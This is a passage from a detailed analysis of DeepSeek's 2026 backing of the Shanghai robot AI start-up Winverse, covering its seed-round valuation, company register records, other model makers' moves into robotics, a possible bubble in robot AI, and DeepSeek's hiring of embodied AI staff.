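Boris Power, who leads applied research at OpenAI, has proposed another way to avoid the delay. During training, a large model would teach its skills to a small model that runs faster and suits a particular job, henry reported. Hu's team at Tencent had used this method, called distillation, for its small April model.

Developers could use a large model to train a small VLA for a robot arm. The large model would attempt a task many times, slowly, on real or simulated robots, while software recorded the camera images and movements and kept the successful attempts. Developers would then train the VLA on these recordings, just as they would on recordings of a person steering the robot. Once trained, the VLA would not need the large model, so it could react quickly and run on the robot without an internet connection.

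At Robocurve's figures of $0.94 per attempt and a 95% success rate, each good recording of the block task would cost about $0.99 in model use. For the puzzle piece, with a 10% success rate, each would cost about $9.40 if the attempts were equally expensive. A thousand good recordings would then cost roughly $1,000 for the block and $9,400 for the puzzle piece, plus the cost of the robot's time and of someone to put the objects back. Both sums are small for an AI company. The method can't produce good recordings of tasks at which the teacher never succeeds, such as the laundry.

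The small model might also copy the teacher's long pauses, so developers would have to remove them or speed up the recordings. Power has described only the general idea, and OpenAI has not published results for a robot trained this way.

### Other model companies enter robotics

Several large AI companies were already working on robots before Robocurve's test, so the test cannot have caused all of the moves below. The source for most of these moves is henry's account of October 2026.

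- **OpenAI** had once closed its robotics team because robot data was expensive, according to 机器之心. In 2026 it restarted the work and moved the team behind its video generator Sora into robotics, under Aditya Ramesh. It is also hiring engineers to design custom actuators, the motors that move a robot's joints, which suggests that it wants to build hardware as well.
- **Anthropic** put Jan Leike, known for research on AI alignment, in charge of its robotics team. It reportedly also hired Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's former head of robotics. In the spring it had discussed buying Physical Intelligence, but the two did not reach an agreement.
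- **Google** develops models for planning and for movement, and works with the robot makers Apptronik and Boston Dynamics. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* presents its latest planning model, which can direct a separate VLA and check whether a task has succeeded.
- **Moonshot**, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, was reportedly recruiting robot AI specialists in September. Staff at other companies had received calls from recruiters.
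- **Zhipu**, another Chinese AI company, set up a joint venture with the automation company 拓斯达 (Topstar) to develop robot models.

OpenAI and Anthropic were also turning to robots, but they were building their own teams, while DeepSeek backed a start-up, Winverse.

### Whether robots will still need specialised models

Some researchers expect general models to take over robot control completely. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one large model to handle both reasoning and movement. The pace of progress supports this view. General models held the first two places in Playground's index of robot models on 23 November. On precision tasks, where general models were weakest in September, the leading model's odds of beating a competitor had risen 21-fold in three months, after a year without measurable progress.

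Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, disagreed, telling Williams that Astra was too slow and reacted poorly to sudden changes. Astra is also far too large to run on a robot, so a robot would probably still need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed.

The disagreement is partly about why the general models improved. If robot skill follows from better reasoning and programming, specialised robot data will lose much of its value. Playground found that coding ability predicted robot ability quite well among 21 language models. But GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, which corresponds to about nine times the odds of beating a competitor. Playground believes the AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, though it admits public results cannot confirm this. If it is right, robot data is still valuable,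 and the largest companies are now competing for it.

By December the evidence that robots need a source of intelligence separate from general-purpose models had weakened, but the need for small, fast models remained strong. A company like Winverse would find it hard to sell a model whose main advantage was understanding instructions, because customers could rent that ability from OpenAI or Anthropic. It would have a better chance with models that run on the robot, react within a fraction of a second and handle delicate contact. Larger models could be used to train these models in some of those skills, so the company would have to collect less data by hand. Competitors could do the same, so it would still need good data on the tasks where the larger models fail.

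DeepSeek would need Winverse less as a supplier if a general model could control robots well. But DeepSeek-Flash's results in September were so poor that DeepSeek had much to learn from a team experienced in vision and robots, whichever kind of model turns out to work better.

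## The Winverse seed round as reported in October 2026

By 12 October DeepSeek had agreed to lead Winverse's seed round but had not completed the investment. All the figures for the deal came from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Most of that month's reporting on Winverse's plans and DeepSeek's motives came from other outlets, which cited different sources or none.

### What Bloomberg's sources said

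Constantin's English summary and 杨's fuller Chinese version both cite people familiar with the matter as saying that DeepSeek was leading a round of tens of millions of dollars at a post-money valuation of about $400 million, and that other investors, including Long-Z, had made commitments. The deal was not final, and its terms could still change. Hu Han, DeepSeek and Long-Z did not reply to Bloomberg's emails seeking comment.

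The founder and the lead investor usually begin a deal by signing a term sheet, a short document that sets out the price and main conditions and is mostly not binding. Lawyers then check the company and draft the contracts, and the investors pay after everyone has signed. The Winverse deal was probably somewhere between the term sheet and payment. The next day, 小饭桌 wrote as if DeepSeek had already invested, which the sources had not said.

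Bloomberg called the deal one of DeepSeek's largest investments in a start-up, but this means little because 虎嗅 could find only one earlier investment in public records, the $20.8 million purchase of Unitree shares. Bloomberg also thought the deal would help DeepSeek move into real-world uses such as humanoid robots in factories. It added that DeepSeek's new funding might let the company back start-ups in general and develop technology with them, but nobody reported a joint development agreement with Winverse.

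Bloomberg's article, as 凤凰网科技 relayed it, wrongly put DeepSeek's stake in Unitree at 2% instead of 0.23%. 刘 published the correct figure from the company database Qichacha the same evening, but 虎嗅 repeated the 2% figure a day later.

### What other outlets added

Bloomberg's sources said almost nothing about what Winverse would make. Four descriptions soon filled the gap:

- 李 wrote that its models would understand spoken instructions and handle complicated tasks, going beyond preset movements and motion control. The article gave no source for this.
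- 小饭桌 wrote that Winverse would make robot brains and no hardware, and that it had no revenue.
- 融中财经 (2026), in *梁文锋，又出手了*, cited the start-up database Dealroom for a similar aim: turning ordinary people's instructions into a robot's actions in unfamiliar places.
- 董 and 赵 (2026), in *梁文锋密集交流具身智能创业者*, an exclusive for 凤凰网科技, cited several people in the industry who said Winverse was not strictly an embodied AI company. They placed it closer to infrastructure, with work on making models run faster.

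The first three descriptions agree, but the fourth suggests a different business. A company that speeds up models could sell its software to many robot makers and other AI firms without having to build the best robot brain itself. It would also address a real problem, since general-purpose models and world models are both slow.

None of the four descriptions came from Winverse, and Hu's past work does not settle the question. He has supervised work on robot models and co-written papers on making training more efficient and stable. His stated direction, embodied AI and world models, could involve building either the models or the software that makes them fast.

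A summary above 小饭桌's article also misreports the robot-arm test. It gives DeepSeek a success rate of 40%, compared with 95% for GPT-6 Astra. The article itself correctly attributes the 40% to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### What the price implies

The share of Winverse on sale depends on the size of the round, and "tens of millions of dollars" covers a wide range. The table assumes that the post-money valuation is exactly $400 million and that DeepSeek supplies half the money. That half share is plausible for a lead investor, but no source reported it. The last column compares the whole round with the $15.8 billion that DeepSeek raised in its own second round.

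| Size of round | Pre-money valuation | Share sold to all investors | DeepSeek's share | Compared with DeepSeek's second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $380 million | 5% | 2.5% | 0.13% |
| $40 million | $360 million | 10% | 5% | 0.25% |
| $80 million | $320 million | 20% | 10% | 0.51% |

In all three cases DeepSeek would be a minority shareholder, and the 1.2512% that company records showed in December is smaller still.

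小饭桌 put the cost at less than a thousandth of the 80 to 100 billion yuan that DeepSeek was then raising. A thousandth of 100 billion yuan is 100 million yuan, or about $15 million, so this is true only if DeepSeek itself put in less than that. Still, even an $80 million round would be a minor expense for DeepSeek.

A seed valuation often depends less on a forecast of sales than on two practical numbers: how much money the company needs and how much of it the founder will give up. If Winverse needed $40 million for chips, robots and salaries, and Hu refused to sell more than 10%, the valuation would follow directly:

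- $40 million ÷ 0.10 = $400 million

Founders have good reason to resist selling more, because later rounds will reduce their share again. If Winverse sold 10% now and 15% in each of three later rounds, the founders and staff would keep 0.90 × 0.85³ ≈ 55% of the company. If Winverse sold 20% now, they would keep about 49% and lose their majority. Nobody has reported how Hu and DeepSeek arrived at their price.

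The $400 million valuation may also overstate what the founders' shares are worth. Start-up investors commonly receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before other shareholders are paid. If investors paid $40 million for a 10% stake in preferred shares and Winverse later sold for $50 million, they could claim $40 million. An ordinary 10% stake would bring in only $5 million. Preferred shares are therefore safer than the founders' ordinary shares, but the post-money valuation applies the same price to both. The October reports do not mention preferred shares, a seat on Winverse's board or any rights to its technology.

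### Funding and prices elsewhere in robot AI

Winverse was looking for money in a very active market. Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) in 322 deals in the first half of 2026, about five times the amount raised a year earlier, according to ITJuzi data reported by Yicai. 小饭桌, also citing ITJuzi, reported that only 202 of the deals had a published amount. Those deals averaged about 460 million yuan ($68 million), so a round of tens of millions was not unusual. However, a few very large deals probably raised the average, and most of the companies were older than Winverse.

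融中财经 gives a much lower total of 43.8 billion yuan for the same period, without naming its source. The two counts probably define the field differently. In the lower count, companies focused on the robot's brain raised 22.3 billion yuan, about half the total, while makers of robot bodies raised 5.6 billion. Investors were putting more money into the kind of work that most outlets expected from Winverse than into robot bodies. Worldwide, robotics and physical AI companies raised nearly $48 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to 小饭桌.

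Several companies that make robot AI had far higher valuations than Winverse:

| Company | Valuation | Date in 2026 | Compared with Winverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winverse | about $0.4 billion, not final | October | 1 |
| Psibot | $1.48 billion | July | 3.7 times |
| Generalist AI | $2 billion | June | 5 times |
| X Square | over $2.8 billion | June | 7 times |
| FieldAI | $10 billion, round in progress | October | 25 times |
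| Physical Intelligence | about $20 billion, in talks | October | 50 times |

X Square, founded in 2023, had the clearest commercial activity. X Square Robot (2026) announced its valuation together with a cleaning service in Shenzhen and Beijing, where its robots work alongside human cleaners. In May it had started placing robots with families for up to a month. It had also published free models, one of which was tested on 17 real-robot tasks and completed over 80% of four of them without extra training. The announcement included no revenue figure, so the services show that X Square had customers or test users but not that it could make money from them.

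Physical Intelligence had products but no revenue. Dina reported on 28 October that it was seeking at least $1 billion, two weeks after it began offering its newest models over the internet. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Robot software startup FieldAI is set to raise $700M* that FieldAI, which sells software that runs other companies' robots, was raising $700 million. Psibot, in Shanghai, builds world models for robots, so it may be the closest match to Hu's stated direction. Dotson (2026) confirms Generalist's $2 billion valuation in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*. Constantin put Skild AI's valuation only "in the billions".

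Winverse was much cheaper than any of these companies, but it was a few months old and had no product or revenue. The other companies had spent years building models and collecting data before they reached such prices. The comparison shows how much investors would pay for success in this field, but not that $400 million was a fair price for a company just starting out.

### Whether the prices are a bubble

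A bubble forms when buyers pay more than a company's likely earnings justify because they expect someone else to pay even more. In November 2025, well before the Winverse report, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots. It noted that more than 150 companies were making them and that many of the robots were very similar.

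Weak commercial use is the main evidence for a bubble. Industry sources told Yicai that robots were still some way from mass deployment, and that once one company found a business model that worked, they expected many others to fail. Liu Yinghang, a partner at the financial advisory firm Scale Partners, told Yicai that robots limited to demonstrations, marketing and research would have only short-term commercial value. "As valuations continue to rise, the bubble will only get bigger," Liu said. By July China had 22 embodied AI "unicorns", or start-ups worth at least $1 billion, and 19 of them had become unicorns that year.

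Even people who benefit from the high prices think the technology is at an early stage. *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Psibot's founder expected embodied AI's "GPT-2 moment" in about two years. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, almost four years before ChatGPT, so on the same timetable robots would reach their equivalent of ChatGPT in about 2032. A new company would have to raise several more rounds of funding before then. Others in the industry, including Spirit AI's chief scientist, are more optimistic.

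融中财经 describes start-ups whose valuations doubled in a short time with no clear improvement in the business. It summarises many investors' attitude as "better to overpay than to miss out" (宁可投贵，不能踏空). It also reports that some investors have doubts about technical executives who start companies, because they may struggle with the commercial side. Hu's strengths are in vision and models that combine images with language, and his team still needs experience with hardware, control and delivering working systems to customers.

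The first of two good replies is that very few people have led teams that train large models and get robots to work, and they are becoming harder to hire. 融中财经 observes that several leading Chinese researchers have left large companies to start their own laboratories instead of joining a competitor. Lin Junyang left Alibaba and received an investment from Tencent, while Hu left Tencent and received an offer from DeepSeek. Buying a stake may be the only way for an AI company to work with someone who no longer wants to be an employee.

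The other reply concerns the size of the possible gain. Suppose DeepSeek pays $20 million for 5% of Winverse, and three later rounds of 15% each reduce its stake to about 3.1%. The value of that stake, and the chance of success needed to justify the price, would depend on what Winverse became:

- If Winverse reached X Square's $2.8 billion, the stake would be worth about $86 million. DeepSeek would break even on average if the chance of this was 23%.
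- If it reached Physical Intelligence's $20 billion, the stake would be worth about $614 million, and a chance of 3.3% would be enough.

These calculations treat every other outcome as a total loss and ignore the years of waiting. They also base the payoff on today's valuations, which sceptics dispute. If a company in Physical Intelligence's position were really worth $4 billion, the stake would be worth about $123 million and the required chance of success would rise from 3.3% to 16%.

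小饭桌 argued that $400 million was not outrageous given the amount of money flowing into the field. This is a weak defence, because in a bubble every price looks reasonable beside the others. The low cost to DeepSeek does not show that the price was fair either, since a rich buyer can afford to overpay. Long-Z's commitment is slightly better evidence, because Long-Z had agreed to the same price without DeepSeek's reasons for wanting a robot AI partner. But Meituan and its affiliates had already backed seven embodied AI companies, including X Square, Galaxea AI and TARS Robotics, so they could expect some of these investments to fail.

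The sceptics have the stronger case about robot AI as a whole, where company valuations have risen much faster than sales. Winverse could still be a sensible investment for DeepSeek, which can afford to lose the money and would gain more than the value of its shares if Winverse succeeded.

### Why DeepSeek would invest instead of building

Citing several unnamed sources, 董 and 赵 reported on 12 October that Liang was considering two ways into embodied AI. DeepSeek could build its own team, which would give it the most control over the technology but require new skills in robot hardware, motion control and data collection. Or it could invest in or partner with other companies. DeepSeek did not respond, according to 融中财经. Liang has not publicly explained his interest in Winverse, so the four explanations that follow are other people's interpretations.

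#### Learning an unfamiliar field

小饭桌 opens its article with 不懂，就投, roughly "if you don't understand it, invest". In its view, a small stake would give DeepSeek information, contacts and an early sense of where the technology was going. If Winverse failed, DeepSeek would lose much less than if its own team had made the same mistakes.

One of 董 and 赵's sources said that Liang did not have much experience in the field and was therefore "learning intensively". Liang was also meeting many founders of embodied AI companies. This is the most direct evidence for any of the four explanations, because it describes what Liang himself knew and did.

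But the source connected the learning with the meetings, which required only Liang's time. A shareholder with a few per cent of a company normally sees its accounts and can talk to its founder, but has no automatic right to see its code, data or unpublished research. DeepSeek would need a separate agreement for those, and nobody has reported one. 小饭桌 also doesn't estimate what an in-house team would cost, so its claim about the savings is plausible but unproven.

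#### Combining Unitree's robots with a model maker

Like 虎嗅, 融中财经 suggested that Winverse could supply a brain for Unitree's robots. It also argued that the robots could record the data Winverse's models would need. Better models would make the robots more useful, and more robots in use would produce more data.

DeepSeek's agreement with Unitree supports part of this idea, because each company promised to favour the other on equal terms. 融中财经 also thought that DeepSeek's staff, about 170 people at the time of the first funding round, could hardly have worked on language models, agents and robot hardware at once. 虎嗅 reported about 500 staff after a wave of hiring, but a company of that size would still have to choose its priorities carefully.

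No report mentions an agreement between Unitree and Winverse. Owning 0.23% of one company and a small part of the other would not let DeepSeek make them work together. Unitree is developing its own models and can also get them elsewhere. Tencent's robotics laboratory, Robotics X, has already connected its Tairos model to Unitree's G1, and an Ant Group company has connected its model to more than 20 types of robot from 17 makers. Winverse would have to compete with them for Unitree's attention.

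An earlier, similar partnership between the American robot maker Figure AI and OpenAI began in 2024 but lasted little more than a year because of the limits of language models, according to 融中财经. Figure then developed its own models, and its valuation rose to $39 billion. The chief technology officer of an embodied AI company warned that close ties could become a burden if the field moved to a different type of model, for example from vision-language-action models to world models.

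#### Pressure from GPT-6 Astra

董 and 赵 suggested that the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra might have been an important reason for DeepSeek's interest in robots. A person close to DeepSeek told them that Liang had recently admitted his company was behind GPT-6 in some abilities. They wrote that this led DeepSeek to ask whether larger language models alone would be enough to compete for artificial general intelligence. 虎嗅 and 小饭桌 repeated the argument the next day.

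Astra was probably not the starting point, because OpenAI released it on 3 September, after Hu had left Tencent in late July to found a company and after DeepSeek's Unitree purchase had become public on 6 August. Astra's release could still have led DeepSeek to move faster or accept a higher price, since the Winverse report came more than a month later. But Liang did not mention robots in the remark that 董 and 赵 reported, and he might have been thinking of abilities in programming or mathematics.

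Astra is a general-purpose model, so its success is a reason for DeepSeek to improve its own models, especially their ability to understand images. But a different industry source told 董 and 赵 that OpenAI was training a separate foundation model for robots, which would suggest that OpenAI did not expect a general model to be enough. The same source said that GPT-6 needed 40 minutes to pick up a cup. That may be an exaggeration or describe one bad demonstration, because a general model's attempts at much harder tasks on a real-robot benchmark took about three minutes in November.

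#### Trust through shared colleagues

虎嗅 gave a more personal explanation, that Liang could learn about Hu from two of Hu's former colleagues, Xie Zhenda and Wei Yixuan, who now work at DeepSeek.

This would help to explain why Liang chose Hu, but not why he invested instead of building a robot team. Trust in Hu would have been an equally good reason to hire him or to ask Xie to start a team. Liang also met many other founders, which suggests that he was comparing candidates and did not simply turn to a familiar name.

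#### Liang's view that robots come last

All four explanations must be consistent with Liang's statements to investors in May that embodied AI came last in his plan and that world models were outside DeepSeek's main work. 虎嗅 concluded that he had broken his own rule within half a year. 小饭桌 described a similar reversal within three months, although the Winverse report came five months after the meeting.

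An investment does not necessarily contradict the plan. Liang objected to DeepSeek spending its own effort on robots too early. In Elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of remarks from the meeting, he calls coding agents the most important work at that stage. In 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he says DeepSeek is very focused, meaning that it has few things to do. Backing Winverse would let other people start on robots while DeepSeek's researchers continued with language models.

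DeepSeek's hiring supports this reading. In September it was looking for about 150 experienced engineers for server software and agents, but no AI researchers, according to 融中财经. Some of its December job advertisements involved embodied AI, which suggests that DeepSeek did not intend to leave the whole field to others for long.

Most likely, Liang expected robots to matter eventually but knew little about them and did not want to distract his own team, so he was willing to spend a small part of DeepSeek's money on a researcher with an excellent record. Astra may have made the decision more urgent, and former colleagues may have made Hu an easier choice. A plan to combine DeepSeek, Winverse and Unitree is the least supported explanation, because it depends on agreements that nobody has reported.

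### Tencent's connection to the deal

融中财经 noted that the flow of money was circular. Hu left Tencent while it was reorganising its AI research to catch up with DeepSeek and other competitors. His new company then secured an agreement for financing from DeepSeek, whose largest outside investor in its first round was Tencent, with about $1.5 billion according to the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie.

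Tencent would indirectly own very little of Winverse. Its first investment in DeepSeek gave it a financial interest of about 2.8%, which fell to about 2.3% when DeepSeek issued new shares in its second round. Tencent invested another 10 billion yuan in that round for about 1.6% more, bringing its total to roughly 4%. If DeepSeek owned 5% of Winverse, Tencent's indirect interest would be 4% of 5%, or 0.2%, worth about $800,000 at a valuation of $400 million. Liang controls the votes attached to Tencent's investment in DeepSeek, so Tencent would have no say in the Winverse deal.

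小饭桌 reports that an internal Tencent assessment found limited further benefit in work on multimodal understanding, the field in which Hu had spent most of his career. In a press report relayed by 融中财经, a person in the industry said that companies find it hard to charge for image recognition, while customers will pay for office software that depends on reasoning, programming and agents. Liang's priorities at DeepSeek in May were much the same. These accounts suggest that Hu's subject was outside the main plans of Tencent and DeepSeek, and that a start-up allowed him to focus on it.

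## Company records, a second start-up and hiring, October to December 2026

On 3 December, seven weeks after Bloomberg's report, DeepSeek's operating company became a 1.2512% shareholder of Shanghai Wenyu Wali Technology (温宇瓦力). Four days later, 智东西 published the entry, which it had found in the company database Qichacha. The published details mention neither Winverse nor Hu Han, so other evidence is needed to establish whether the entry records the seed round.

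### What the register shows

Wenyu Wali was founded on 31 August, about a month after Hu left Tencent. Its registered business covers AI software, data services, the development of intelligent robots, and the sale of intelligent and industrial robots. Chinese companies often register more activities than they plan to carry out, so it may not sell robots. 智东西 found no public website for the company. 快科技's *DeepSeek完成第四笔机器人投资！* (2026) noted that nobody could yet verify who was on the core team, what the company was making or whether it had raised money before.

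Luo Kun (罗锟) is the legal representative, who can sign on the company's behalf. He Mu (何牧) is the largest known shareholder, with 45.3704%, and 证券时报 also identifies He Mu as the company's actual controller. Three limited partnerships, Shanghai Wali No. 1, No. 2 and No. 3, also own shares, according to 叶.

Three other investors joined at the same time as DeepSeek:

- Centurium Capital III Ltd, which 叶 links to the Chinese private equity firm Centurium Capital (大钲资本)
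- Ancient Spark Limited
- Horizon Lynx Investment, Ltd.

No report says who owns Ancient Spark or Horizon Lynx. The published lists of new shareholders end with "and others", so there may be more than these four.

TechNode's *DeepSeek takes stake in Shanghai robotics startup* (2026), which summarises an article in The Beijing News, describes the investment as part of an angel round completed on 3 December but gives no amount. Investors usually sign contracts before a company updates its register entry, so DeepSeek had probably committed somewhat earlier.

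On 8 December, shares in several Chinese companies associated with "physical AI" rose by more than 10%, and one, 海天瑞声, rose by its daily limit of 20%. 叶 attributed the rise to the register change, but did not report that any of these companies did business with Wenyu Wali.

### Whether Wenyu Wali is Winverse

The best evidence is a set of trademark applications. 叶 saw in the Tianyancha database that Wenyu Wali had applied to trademark the name "Winverse" on 15 October, then found seven related applications on the trademark office's website. 胡 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek多起机器人布局曝光，具身智能版图渐显* that they covered seven classes of goods and services and all had the same date. Some were still waiting for examination in December.

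The trademark applications alone would prove little, because Bloomberg had published the name three days earlier and China generally gives a trademark to whoever applies first. A stranger could have applied hoping to sell the name to its real user, or the real Winverse could have hurried to protect it.

DeepSeek's investment makes the first explanation, that Wenyu Wali had nothing to do with Winverse, very unlikely. It would mean that DeepSeek agreed to back one new robot AI company and then bought shares in another that was trying to register the first one's name. Wenyu Wali is also as young as Winverse and works in the same field, and its angel round matches the seed round that Bloomberg described. The Chinese name may even be a play on the English one, since 温 (wēn) sounds a little like "win" and 宇 is the first character of 宇宙, "universe".

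Three facts remain unexplained.

叶 did not find Hu Han among the direct shareholders, and 胡 did not find him among the company's main staff. Hu may have an interest in one of the three Wali partnerships, since founders of Chinese start-ups often hold shares through limited partnerships. The register normally lists the partners in such partnerships, which is how the 31 investors in DeepSeek's second round became known, but no outlet has published the Wali partners' names.

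He Mu owns almost half of the company, but none of the reports explains who He Mu is or how He Mu and Luo Kun are connected with Hu. Investors in such a young company would normally want its founder to own a large part of it. Either Hu owns a stake indirectly, or the arrangement is unusual in some way that nobody has explained.

The December reports do not list Long-Z, the only other investor named in October, among the shareholders. It may have invested through another company or be one of the unnamed "others". It may also have dropped out, since Bloomberg's sources had warned that the investors could change.

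By 8 December no outlet had published a confirmation from DeepSeek, Hu or Wenyu Wali. 叶 wrote only that the trademark filings echoed the October report. Wenyu Wali is very probably Winverse's Chinese company, but it might be one of several companies in a group. Winverse is less likely to have a parent company abroad, because DeepSeek and the other investors became direct shareholders of Wenyu Wali. Investors in a group with a foreign parent usually buy shares in the parent, which owns the Chinese business.

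### What the shares may have cost

Wenyu Wali's registered capital rose from 1,000,000 yuan to 1,102,041 yuan when the new investors joined. DeepSeek's share of that capital is 13,789 yuan (about $2,000), which is not the price it paid. Registered capital is a nominal sum that sets each shareholder's stake. Investors usually pay far more than the nominal value of their shares, and the company keeps the difference as a reserve.

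The figures do give the proportions:

- new shares: 102,041 ÷ 1,102,041 ≈ 9.26% of the company
- DeepSeek's shares: 13,789 ÷ 1,102,041 ≈ 1.25% of the company
- DeepSeek's part of the new shares: 13,789 ÷ 102,041 ≈ 13.5%

Turning these into prices requires three assumptions: that Wenyu Wali is Winverse, that the investors paid the price reported in October, and that the register shows the whole round. At a post-money valuation of $400 million, the result is:

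- the whole round: 9.26% of $400 million ≈ $37 million
- DeepSeek's investment: 1.25% of $400 million ≈ $5 million

A round of $37 million fits Bloomberg's "tens of millions of dollars". This match only weakly supports the three assumptions, because many start-ups sell roughly a tenth of their shares in an early round.

DeepSeek's part is a slightly better check. Without rounding, it comes to $5.005 million, about $5,000 more than an even $5 million. Investors like to commit round sums, and a random amount would fall this close to a whole number of millions only about 1% of the time. This is a modest sign that the valuation reported in October was right and applied to this company, though it would be weaker evidence if the parties had set the price in yuan.

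He Mu's 45.3704% stake corresponds to 500,000 yuan of registered capital, exactly half of the one million yuan the company had before the round. The table assumes that all the new shares went to new investors and that no old shares changed hands.

| Shareholders | Registered capital (yuan) | Share of the company | Value at $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| He Mu | 500,000 | 45.37% | $181.5 million |
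| Other original shareholders | 500,000 | 45.37% | $181.5 million |
| DeepSeek | 13,789 | 1.25% | $5.0 million |
| Other new investors | 88,252 | 8.01% | $32.0 million |

He Mu therefore probably owned half of Wenyu Wali before the round, and the partnerships probably owned most or all of the other half. If Hu has an indirect interest, it is most likely in that other half.

#### DeepSeek as lead investor

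DeepSeek's 1.25% stake is surprisingly small, since it was supposed to lead the round. If the three other named investors bought all the remaining new shares, they own 2.67% each on average, so at least one of them must have bought more than twice as much as DeepSeek. DeepSeek bought 13.5% of the new shares, so it could have been the largest investor only if the round had at least eight investors.

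Bloomberg's report could still be correct despite the small stake, because a lead investor does not have to supply the most money. DeepSeek's name and its knowledge of large models may have been worth more to Winverse than a bigger payment, and other investors may have accepted the price because DeepSeek had.

The terms may also have changed after October, or the record may be incomplete. Start-ups sometimes receive the money from a funding round in stages, so DeepSeek could buy more shares later. It could also own part of another company in the same group.

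A higher valuation is a less convincing explanation. If DeepSeek paid $20 million for its 1.25%, the whole company would be worth about $1.6 billion, four times the figure reported in October. The round would then have raised about $148 million, well above "tens of millions".

If DeepSeek did pay about $5 million, that was roughly a quarter of what it had paid for its Unitree shares in August. It would have little influence as a shareholder unless its contract gave it special rights.

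### Three robot investments or four

快科技 called Wenyu Wali DeepSeek's fourth robot investment of 2026, counting Unitree, Ligewanwu (理格万物) and Winverse as the other three. 智东西 also described Winverse and Wenyu Wali separately but did not number them. Both outlets treated a deal reported in October and a shareholding registered in December as two investments. If Winverse and Wenyu Wali are the same company, DeepSeek had made three robot investments that year.

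The headline of 界面新闻's *三个月三次出手！DeepSeek再投一家具身智能公司* (2026) gives a different total, three investments in three months, but may still contain the same double counting. DeepSeek's Unitree purchase became public on 6 August, four months before the article, so a strict three-month count would leave it out. That count would reach three only by including Winverse, Wenyu Wali and Ligewanwu separately, and the correct number would be two.

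The difference matters because a fourth deal would suggest that DeepSeek was investing in robotics faster than it was.

### Yu Tao and Ligewanwu

Ligewanwu is a Beijing company whose legal representative is Yu Tao (俞涛). Like Hu, Yu is a former Tencent researcher, but his work has dealt more with the robot's body. He was a senior researcher on Tencent AI Lab's Juewu (绝悟) team, where he worked on reinforcement learning. He then led work on foundation models for humanoids at the Chinese robot maker LimX Dynamics (逐际动力).

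At LimX Dynamics, Yu's team built a whole-body control system called LimX-WBT, according to henry. The company also calls it "System 0", because it is the lowest layer of the robot's software. henry contrasted Yu's knowledge of how a body moves with Hu's knowledge of how AI interprets visual input.

Yu's new company, Ligewanwu, aims to combine large language models with embodied AI. That could mean connecting a general model, which follows instructions well but is slow, to a fast controller of the kind Yu has already built. GPT-6 Astra failed to control a four-legged robot's walking directly, which shows why such a controller would be useful. But Ligewanwu's design is not public, and its plans may be different.

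On 18 October henry relayed a report from a Chinese outlet, Top华人科创社, that DeepSeek was among Winverse's investors. Henry's headline stated that Liang had already invested, although the deal was then unconfirmed. In December 胡 and 智东西 reported DeepSeek's investment as fact. 胡 called the funding an angel round and named two other investors, Sequoia China (红杉中国) and Monolith (砺思资本), which had also backed DeepSeek's first round.

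Neither December article gives the size of the round, DeepSeek's share or a source for its participation. The only valuations come from the October rumour, which put the company at about $70 million in one round and $200 million in another. It is unclear which, if either, applied to DeepSeek.

With Ligewanwu, DeepSeek had a connection to each main part of a humanoid: Unitree for the body, Yu for movement, and Hu for vision and robot models. These connections could equally be a plan to assemble a complete robot or a set of small bets on different people and approaches. No report describes an agreement between Ligewanwu and either of the other two companies. Ligewanwu and Winverse might become competitors, since both could sell software that controls robots.

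### DeepSeek's own hiring

On 1 December Yicai's *独家丨Deepseek官网正式放出具身智能方向人才岗位* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's website was advertising a job that included embodied AI. An industry source told Yicai that people in the field had heard rumours of such hiring for some time and had reliable news of it in early or mid-October, so DeepSeek was probably looking for robot AI specialists around the time it agreed to back Winverse.

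DeepSeek advertised two relevant positions:

- **Multimodal understanding researcher** (data, algorithms or embodied AI). The advertisement describes the team's mission as giving models eyes and a body. The work includes improving the part of a model that processes images, training the model in its early and later stages, embodied AI, and designing tests.
- **Agent data strategy engineer** (chips, security, games, embodied AI and other fields). This position concerns the data that agents learn from. Embodied AI is only one of several fields it covers.

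Yicai reported that applicants for the researcher's job must understand robot data, model training and robot control. They must also be able to use the results of simulations or tests on real robots to find problems and improve the model. TechNode adds that relevant experience includes robot demonstrations, motion capture (recording how a person moves), simulation and physical tests. 证券时报 attributes almost the same requirements to the data engineer's job, so they may apply to both jobs, or one outlet may have mixed up the two jobs.

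The advertisements show that DeepSeek wanted some robot expertise inside the company. Someone who only studies images would not need to understand robot control, and analysing results from real robots requires access to robots or to another company's recordings. DeepSeek could get both from Unitree, which it had agreed to favour when buying robots.

But the jobs do not amount to a complete robotics department, because both involve models or data and neither involves designing motors, hands or whole robots. OpenAI, by contrast, was hiring engineers to design custom actuators. The researcher would join a team that mainly works on multimodal models, which suggests that DeepSeek wanted its general model to learn about the physical world. Such a model could direct robots as GPT-6 Astra does, a task at which DeepSeek's existing models had performed very poorly in September. No report gives the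 number of people DeepSeek planned to hire.

In October 董 and 赵 reported that Liang was choosing between building a team and investing in others. By December DeepSeek was doing both on a small scale. This makes sense, because a company with no robot specialists would find it hard to judge a start-up's work or use its results. DeepSeek also moved closer to Winverse's field by recruiting people for the kind of multimodal work that Hu had led at Tencent.

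MiniMax, another Chinese model company, also advertised in early December for an engineer to develop robot brains, 证券时报 reported. People in the industry told 胡 they were not surprised and expected more model companies to follow.

One of them thought that the change would be hardest on small robot AI start-ups. Established robot companies have customers using their machines, and large model companies have computing power and many skilled researchers. Small start-ups have no obvious advantage over either. Hu also found that several robot companies had begun testing Astra and similar models on their own machines and had built software to connect the models to the robots. Winverse could gain some of a model company's advantages through DeepSeek, but only if the two agreed to share computing power or research. Nobody had reported such an agreement by 8 December, and a stake of 1.25% would give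 DeepSeek little financial reason to offer one.
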